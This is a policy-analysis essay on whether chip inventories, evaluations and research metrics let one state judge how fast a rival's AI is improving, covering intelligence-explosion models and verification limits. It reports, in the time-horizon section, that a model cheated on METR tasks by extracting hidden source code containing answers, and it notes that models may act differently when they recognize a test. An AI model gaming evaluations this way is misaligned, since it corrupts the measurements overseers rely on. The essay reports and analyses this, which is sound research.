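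A finite supply of discoveries would set a different kind of limit. In Burtsev's model, as a field nears its limits, σ grows without bound, R falls toward zero and the acceleration ends. Engineers can sometimes identify such limits for one component. For example, a program that already runs at half its hardware's maximum speed can at most double in speed. For AI research as a whole, nobody knows where the limit lies, and a new kind of model could move it. Even a fixed limit reassures a rival only if it lies below the decisive level of capability. The limit was fixed in all of Burtsev's simulations, including the one that went from AGI to superintelligence in half a year.

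The third possibility is the time one cycle of the loop takes, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The equation dA/dt = g × A^E treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery helped the next one instantly. In practice, a laboratory must first test a new method, train a system with it and put that system to work. Ord proves that if the generation time has a minimum, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain in each cycle, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Li and colleagues get the same result for a fixed delay in their model.

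That still leaves room for very fast growth. The next table keeps E at 1.3 and starts each row at a rate that would triple *A* in a year. In every row but the last, a gain helps with further research only once the cycle is complete.

| Length of one cycle | *A* after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0 | 11 | 58 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 15 | 130 |
| 1 month | 3.6 | 28 | 2,300 |
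| No delay | 3.8 | 36 | about 3 million |

Burtsev derives a limit that depends on the cycle alone. An advance returns once per cycle, at most R times as large as before. So however many researchers and chips a laboratory adds, a small lead cannot grow at a rate faster than

ln R ÷ τ

where τ (tau) is the length of the cycle. With R at 1.5, a lead needs at least 1.7 cycles to double. If the cycle takes six months, that is about 10 months. If it takes one month, it is under two. The scale is logarithmic, so a laboratory whose lead doubles goes from doing research at half its rival's cost to doing it at a quarter. The formula applies to small leads and a constant R, and R could rise in the meantime.

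A minimum cycle length is probably the most useful of the three limits for a state that fears being overtaken, because it is stated in months. If a rival showed that its cycle could not fall below six months, the state would know something about how long it had to respond. But a laboratory has many loops. Ord's examples include designing better chips, making the first and longest stage of training more efficient, letting a model adjust its own weights, and rewriting the surrounding software through which it acts. A new chip design takes years to reach a data center, while a change to the surrounding software may be in use the same day. A declared interval between major training runs would put no limit on the faster loops. The loops may also shorten as efficiency improves. In a 1985 thought experiment, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of the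 computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole series is over within four years. Real cycles would presumably reach some minimum, but the current cycle length is weak evidence of what it would be.

### How far to trust these models

None of this rests on well-measured quantities. Burtsev chose his values to illustrate different outcomes and says no direct estimates exist for most of them. Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough calibration that puts current feedback below the threshold but apparently strengthening, and stress that it is very uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes the preliminary evidence to show that an explosion driven by software alone is possible, which is weaker than saying it is likely.

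The shape of the equation is also an assumption. Ord notes that economists raise *A* to a fixed power mainly because it is convenient. If *A* instead grew at a rate proportional to *A* multiplied by its own logarithm, it would outgrow every exponential but never become infinite. Extrapolating a well-fitting curve has also failed before. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data and, as Li and colleagues recall, found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By the 1970s the feedback behind that growth had changed and population growth was slowing.

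It is also unclear what *A* measures. Ord objects that an explosion in efficiency is not yet one in intelligence, since it may give a laboratory many more copies of the same researcher without making any of them smarter. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on improving its intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect less growth. Past improvements in algorithms have mostly helped very large training runs, and if that continues, better algorithms will yield little until the laboratory also has more chips to train with. They also think that an acceleration could stay narrow, with AI becoming very good at tasks with easily checked results, such as programming, and improving much less elsewhere. That might reassure a rival that fears losing an economic race, but it would do little to reassure one that fears automated hacking.

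These doubts weaken any forecast drawn from the models, but the case against inferring speed from declared holdings requires only that feedback strength (E) could plausibly lie on either side of 1 and that a chip count or test score does not determine which. Strong evidence that E always stays well below 1 would undo most of the case. If E were between 0.5 and 0.8, efficiency in the worked example would be 4.4 to 6.2 times as high after two years, a range a rival could plan for. Li and colleagues quote an estimate of the returns to research under full automation whose 90 percent interval corresponds to an E of roughly 0.7 to 2.1. From the same starting level and rate, the low end of that interval gives about a 5.5-fold gain in two years, while at the high end the equation gives infinite efficiency within ten months.

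## What chip and data-center counts say about speed

Chips are the closest equivalent to centrifuges among the things a state might declare about its AI. They are physical objects that inspectors can count, and developers cannot train models without them. A chip's speed is even easier to establish than a centrifuge's output, because an inspector can run a standard test on the chip and will get the same result a year later.

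A chip count also puts a firm limit on how fast a state can compute. The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a common GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. It performs about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic developers use for training. If state B's 500,000 chips are H100s, they can perform at most 5 × 10^20 operations a second, however clever B's engineers are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI, two of which would ban training runs above 10^27 operations. At that rate, B could pass the threshold in 23 days. A state with 5,000 H100s would need more than six years, so its neighbors could stop worrying about a run of that size.

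New chips are hard to make in secret because they depend on so few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and one, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from the factory to a data center and monitor it there with cameras and power meters. As a last resort, they could cut the electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to be technically sufficient for the chips it covers, but they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Under a confidence-building measure, nobody would have the right to halt a factory or cut a data center's power.

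### Chips missing from the list

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a limit on AI hardware into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips out of unmonitored ones, and finding hidden capacity that already exists. They conclude that the third is likely to fail first.

Their figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips with no known owner. That is about 5 percent of the total, but twice the number on state B's entire list.

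A large data center is easy to find. One that holds 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. One with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of cooling unit found on many hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. A program that searched satellite images found every known data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single test with public images, and intelligence agencies may do better, but no one in the sample was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult.

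If a company in B rents computing power in a third country, B can truthfully leave the chips off its list, because they are neither on its territory nor its property. The host country may list them without knowing who uses them. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers to close this gap, but only two of the eight proposals include that requirement.

A moderately incomplete list of chips may distort estimates of speed less than one might expect. Suppose B declares 500,000 chips and hides another 100,000. Its total is then 20 percent higher than A believes. If B's algorithmic efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year, better methods produce the same gain in less than two months. The hidden chips matter more if B uses them only for research. If B uses only 100,000 of its declared chips for research, the hidden ones double its research capacity.

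The problem also gets worse with time. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous capability requires, and faster chips let a developer fit the same computation into a smaller building. If a capability takes 10^27 operations today, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need over three years to perform them. If the requirement fell to a tenth, the same cluster would need less than four months. The requirement would fall that far in 22 months if efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year, or in one year if it improved 10-fold. Unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb, the computation required shrinks over time, so an inspector who can find every site big enough to matter today may be unable to do so two years later.

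### The same chips on different work

Even a complete list doesn't show what the chips are doing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how many automated researchers one company could run. Models produce text in tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words, and OpenAI's chips for running finished models can generate around 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day.

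10^13 tokens per day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

The estimate allows for a tenfold error either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. It also assumes a model that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models. Current models do not match expert researchers. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

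Suppose B had such a model and the same capacity as OpenAI. It would have 200,000 automated researchers if it gave 1 percent of that capacity to research and 10 million if it gave half, but its declaration would be the same in both cases. A similar shift has already begun on a smaller scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months.

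An inspector inside the building might not notice the change either. Training is recognizable because thousands of chips exchange data constantly, but a chip answering a customer's question may be running the same model as one writing code for the laboratory's staff. Customers would be the first to notice a large shift, since B would have to raise prices or turn them away. A company with spare chips, or one willing to slow its customers' service a little, could avoid this signal too.

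### What better methods add to a fixed count

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency differ partly because some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, while others include the later stages that train it to reason and follow instructions. The table gives several estimates, most of which Cunningham and colleagues collected, and applies each to B's 500,000 chips.

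| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Gain after two years | Chips B would need to match this with today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.1 million |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 3.1 million |
| Pretraining, estimate from 2024 | 3-fold | 9-fold | 4.5 million |
| All stages, estimate from 2025 | 3.5-fold | 12-fold | 6.1 million |
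| All software gains in training, doubling every 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 40-fold | 20 million |
| All stages, estimate from 2026 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 50 million |

The 3.5-fold and 10-fold estimates both cover every stage, so they are the fairest pair to compare. After two years, B's 500,000 chips would do the work of 6.1 million chips at the lower rate and 50 million at the higher rate, which is more than twice as many as now exist in the world. A's inspectors could visit all six data centers every month during that time and find the same number of chips on each visit.

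Inspectors can see progress that comes from adding chips. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold in two years. At the 3.5-fold rate, better methods contribute slightly more than this growth in capacity, and a chip count misses that contribution entirely.

The estimates are uncertain because researchers usually cannot observe algorithmic progress directly. They calculate how much a model's performance has improved and subtract the part that extra training computation would explain. Suppose a new model used four times the computation of an older one, but matching its performance with the old methods would have taken 12 times the older model's computation. The new methods are then three times as efficient. An outsider who wrongly believes that the new model used six times the computation will conclude that they are only twice as efficient.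 Public figures for training computation have been poor since 2024, so such errors are likely. A state could correct them by declaring how much computation went into each model, which is a different figure from the number of chips it owns.

Researchers also made these estimates while laboratories were adding chips quickly. The first two rows of the table suggest that some new methods work well only in very large training runs, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from hardware. A state that kept its chip inventory fixed for two years might improve more slowly than any estimate for the largest models implies.

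### Whether more researchers need more chips

If research consists largely of running experiments, a laboratory with a million automated researchers and a fixed number of chips will have a long queue for the chips. The shortage matters much less if researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by designing and choosing them better. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is how strongly buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change. A value of 2 means that when computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, companies use 2 percent more of it per researcher. If the value is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below 1, they are complements and the scarcer input limits output.

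Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In their baseline version, they compared the two changes directly and got an elasticity of 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

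Whitfill and Wu's other version reflects the possibility that researchers may have to run a test nearly as large as a huge training run to learn what works in it. It therefore replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

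The table shows how much depends on this number if a laboratory's computing power for experiments stays fixed while its research labor grows. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights for the two inputs assumed here for illustration. Each entry is the factor by which total research effort rises.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
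|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 16 | 325 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | none |

The third row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, their baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line, which implies a ceiling on research effort. That ceiling is 325 times today's level, so it would offer little reassurance.

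The data are too limited to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used one third as much as training. This ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10 percent.

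An error in the ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but assuming a constant ratio weakens the second version in particular. If research always gets a third as much computing power as training, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same every year, and only the number of employees can respond to prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" for that reason. The baseline is also flawed, because adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not happen if raw computing power is the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

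Chips might also limit progress because new methods have mostly helped in very large training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found such methods because they expected ever larger runs. A laboratory that could not get more chips would have a reason to look for methods that suit the chips it has.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also let the hardware change in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has several research sectors, and a discovery in one can speed up work in the others. Higher output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. In their model, tasks that resist automation don't prevent this if the automation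 of other tasks advances fast enough.

Davidson and colleagues' result is compatible with the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's, because progress on tasks that only people can do need not remove the obstacle of experiments that need 10,000 chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which also studies whether acceleration can outlast the hard tasks, explicitly leaves shortages of experimental computing power to later work. The six-year path would be easier to observe, because new chips and data centers take years to build and repeated counts would record some of the growth. Acceleration through software alone would give inspectors much less to see.

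### The limits that a count supports

State A could try to turn these views into an upper limit on B's progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* contains a calculation for the case in which computing power for experiments is never a constraint. Automated researchers do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, efficiency is 512 times as high and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. B's 500,000 chips would then do the work of 256 million. On this view, the inventory sets no useful limit on what B can reach in two years.

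Suppose instead that chips and researchers are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, and that the other values in that calculation stay the same. Even unlimited researchers could then only double research effort, which would make discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. The calculation also assumes that past discoveries have little effect on the pace of new ones. B's efficiency could then be at most about 11 times as high after two years. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing and the limit is about fivefold. State A could plan for either limit. Its uncertainty about B's current rate of progress would also matter less, since starting rates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year give limits of about 8-fold and 13-fold.

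Even then, A would have to allow for B reassigning chips. If B uses half of its chips for experiments and could switch the rest to that work, research effort could rise fourfold, and the two-year limit would go from 11-fold to about 27-fold. A can use a count of B's chips to work out how large such a switch could be. But the calculation still depends on the elasticity of substitution, and if that is 0.89, the limit is more than 10,000-fold.

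Small experiments could also weaken the limit. If researchers can learn what works at full scale from a test one-thousandth the size, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability to extrapolate as fixed and show that a fixed value doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible. But automated researchers might get better at it, and each improvement would raise the limit without adding chips.

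Physics must still set some maximum on what 500,000 chips can achieve, whatever the software, because computation takes energy and time. But that maximum could be very far above what they achieve now. B's chips draw roughly 500 megawatts and a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least 25 million minds of human ability on the electricity B already uses, though perhaps not on B's present chips.

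Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat how far an explosion would go as depending on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further software research, and the distance to such limits. They estimate a 60 percent chance that an explosion, if it happened, would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Three years of algorithmic progress alone would make software 43 times more efficient at a 3.5-fold yearly gain, and 1,000 times more efficient at a 10-fold yearly gain. To rule out such a year, A would need to know that B's software was within a factor of 43, or perhaps 1,000, of the best that is physically possible. If the true maximum were 10,000 times today's level, B could improve tenfold every year for four years before reaching it.

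## What model evaluations say about the next model

A chip count leaves out the quality of B's software. A *model evaluation*, in which testers give a model a set of tasks and score the results, reflects that quality because better training methods produce better models. A might therefore learn more from B's test scores than from its chip count. But each score applies to one model, with one set of tools, on one set of tasks, on one date, and A wants to know about a model that B has not built yet.

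The same model can score very differently depending on its *harness*, the software that passes it information and carries out its commands. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for one model on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. If B declared the lower score while its engineers worked with the better harness, the declaration would be true, but A would still underestimate B.

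### Models that outsiders have not tested

Outside testers can test only the models a developer gives them, and a developer can use a model long before releasing it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, it was already using the model internally, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety documentation. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that reached "High" on its scale for AI self-improvement, one level below the top. Before the release, a foreign government could look up only the scores of weaker models.

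Unreleased models can also change the apparent rate of progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for models that the company had not released. Anthropic had already reported that its scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR put the figure at 1.9 and attributed the difference to the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes Anthropic's figure, so the two estimates do not clearly differ. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone allowed a calmer reading, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, and the internal models rule that reading out.

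METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and sometimes takes much longer to publish. In May 2026 it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5 that was 320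 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

To place that point on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Its January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It considers any horizon above 16 hours measured with these tasks unreliable.

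OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into this limit in June 2026, and it also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
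|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The figures differ so much because the top of the curve depends on a few long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of those tasks, and the interval stretched from less than two working days to more than five working years. Even Sol's rank depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. The highest figure would have put it far ahead of both.

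METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, partly from other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable way to judge the danger of one model, but state A wants to know whether B has broken away from the trend, and it can't learn that from an estimate based partly on the trend. Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

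Testers can raise a test's ceiling by adding harder tasks, as METR did in November 2026 in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's account of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

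However, changing the tasks makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon was 59 times as long as GPT-4's on the new tasks, compared with 16 times on the old ones.

### How quickly a score goes out of date

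ARC-AGI-3 allows a cleaner comparison because the ARC Prize Foundation has scored successive models on the same standard harness. The best model at the test's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. A government that was accurately told in the spring that a rival's model scored 0.5 percent would have had a badly outdated picture of the rival's capabilities by the end of the summer.

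The March and July scores were not enough to predict the September score, because they did not show which growth curve to use. A straight line through them gives about 40 percent in early September, while constant percentage growth gives roughly the top of the scale. The actual result fell between the two.

Test percentages are also a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. Astra's score was about 125 times that of Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean it was 125 times as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every available measure of AI. Celsius degrees are all the same size, so it makes sense to say that one day warmed up twice as much as another. AI has no scale on which each step represents the same gain in ability, so scores can usually rank models without showing whether the latest gain was larger than the one before. If Lewis is right, A could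 learn from a series of declared scores that B is improving without learning whether the improvement is speeding up.

Time horizons partly address this, since an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test. But going from one hour to two may be harder or easier for a model than going from 20 hours to 40.

### From repeated tests to a rate

If a single score ages quickly, A could ask B to run the same tests every few months. A series of scores would show how fast B's models are improving, which is closer to what A wants to know. The best-developed example is METR's time horizons, which track the length of task that leading models can complete. That length has risen fairly steadily over several years, doubling repeatedly, but the estimated doubling time depends on how far back the analyst looks. The table uses METR's estimates from January 2026 and projects each forward from Claude Opus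 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

The trend from the longest window reaches tasks of less than two working weeks after two years, while the trend from the shortest reaches tasks that take most of a working year. More data has not removed the difference. A later fit that Poleg reports, with models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. An analyst who thinks that AI development changed in 2024 has a reason to ignore earlier models, but that leaves only a handful, so one unusual result can move the estimate.

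In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she went higher because recent progress looked faster. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged the same result to be only slightly above the trend and well within its margin of error. Both readings were defensible, because the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update suggests that Cotra was right to revise her forecast. A working week is about 40 hours, near the top of the range she had thought likely, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

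Even if A and B agreed on a window and measured the past rate exactly, A would still have to decide whether the rate will continue. METR draws an exponential trend because it fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite in finite time. People did most of the research in those years, so the fit is weak evidence about a period in which AI systems do more of it. METR also declines to fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A curve that is about to steepen is difficult to fit for the same reasons.

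Neither B's scores nor their rate of increase would show whether B has reached self-sustaining acceleration, because progress can be rapid without it and it does not begin at any particular level of capability. Burtsev argues that to find out, an observer would have to measure how much each generation of models contributes to the next and how much harder progress is becoming.

An evaluation can support a forecast if the testers also know how the next model will be made. After testing GPT-5 in 2025, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research. It later put the time horizon of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the earlier trend. The forecast held, but it applied only as long as OpenAI made no major change to the models' architecture, their training incentives or what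 they could do in the world. A could rely on a similar forecast for B only if it knew that B had made no such change, and training methods are among the things B most wants to keep secret.

### Tests of research skill

The most relevant tests for a state that fears automated AI research are those in which models attempt that research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) treats these tests as leading indicators, because models should show the ability to do the work before laboratories hand it over to them. It also notes that most existing benchmarks focus on software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating ideas and choosing which to pursue.

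Software engineering is easier to test because a computer can score the result. RE-Bench, for example, sets seven engineering problems in machine learning and compares agents (models that carry out a task by themselves over many steps) with human experts under the same time limits. In another kind of test, agents try to shorten the training of a small model of about GPT-2's ability, and they have beaten the human record. Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of efficiency gain to illustrate algorithmic progress, so agents can already make some of the improvements that A worries about, at least on a small scale.

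Open-ended research is harder to score. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers did not know who wrote them. One of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. Such results are weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and publicize only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

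In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for chips. One of the original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

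The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, and one described a central conclusion as "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

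The agents' early ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they abandoned them after small, weak experiments and then wrote papers about why nothing had worked. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents had more than half their model budget left at the end. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared.

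Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less patient with a different approach. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions. The median forecast was a 30 percent chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper, so the rejections were not very surprising. Most of the coauthors also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

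Newer models still seem weak in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two led its general index of capability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this conclusion some support, with an estimated success rate of 46 percent on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

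These failures should reassure A only to the extent that AI progress needs good judgment, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much it does. If most gains come from trying many small changes and keeping those that raise a score, agents that cannot write a good paper could still speed up a laboratory considerably while people choose the direction. B could therefore truthfully declare that none of its models can do AI research unaided, even as its research accelerates. METR (2026) made a related objection to a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, finding that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated.

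Judgment might also improve quickly. The AI that checked the agents' drafts never accepted one in about 15 rounds of review. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train models on their verdicts, much as they already train models on programming tasks with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewers are this reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

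Still, A would learn more from a research-skill test of B's best current model than from a chip count. Suppose A thinks the model has a 90 percent chance of failing if B's research is slow and a 25 percent chance if it is in a fast, automated phase. A failure would then lower A's estimate of the chance that B is in the fast phase from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But B might submit an older model and keep its best one for its own researchers. If that possibility raises the chance of a failure in the fast phase to 70 percent, the same result would lower A's estimate only to about 16 percent.

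## Figures that bear on the rate of improvement

Besides counting B's chips and testing its models, A could ask how much effort B puts into the research that turns chips into better models, how much improvement results, and how much of that research B's own models now do. Laboratories need many of these figures for their own planning, and in 2026 several American developers published some of them.

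### The parts of the feedback loop

No laboratory can read feedback strength, E, off its accounts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration into three quantities that a laboratory could try to estimate. Acceleration sustains itself when

return to research × effort gained from better models × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

This is the same condition as E > 1, unless past discoveries are enough to sustain the acceleration by themselves.

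The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. While progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If B's efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the return is 1. If B has to triple its effort twice, a ninefold rise, to triple its efficiency once, the return is 0.5.

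Research effort combines people, computing power for experiments, and computing power that runs models as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure its growth by averaging the growth rates of the three, weighting each by its share of research spending. Suppose a laboratory spends 30 percent of its research budget on staff, 60 percent on experiments and 10 percent on running its own models. If in one year its staff doubles, its experimental computing triples and its models' computing grows 20-fold, its research effort grows about 3.2-fold, and the 10 percent spent on models accounts for a quarter of that growth. This method assumes that the laboratory divides its money well. If it doesn't, the weights reflect only what its managers believe each input is worth.

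The second quantity is how much more research a laboratory gets done when its models improve by a given amount. Cunningham and colleagues call it the hardest of the three to measure. The third is how much a model's capability rises when its algorithms improve. It is the best measured, because researchers have long studied how capability rises with computation.

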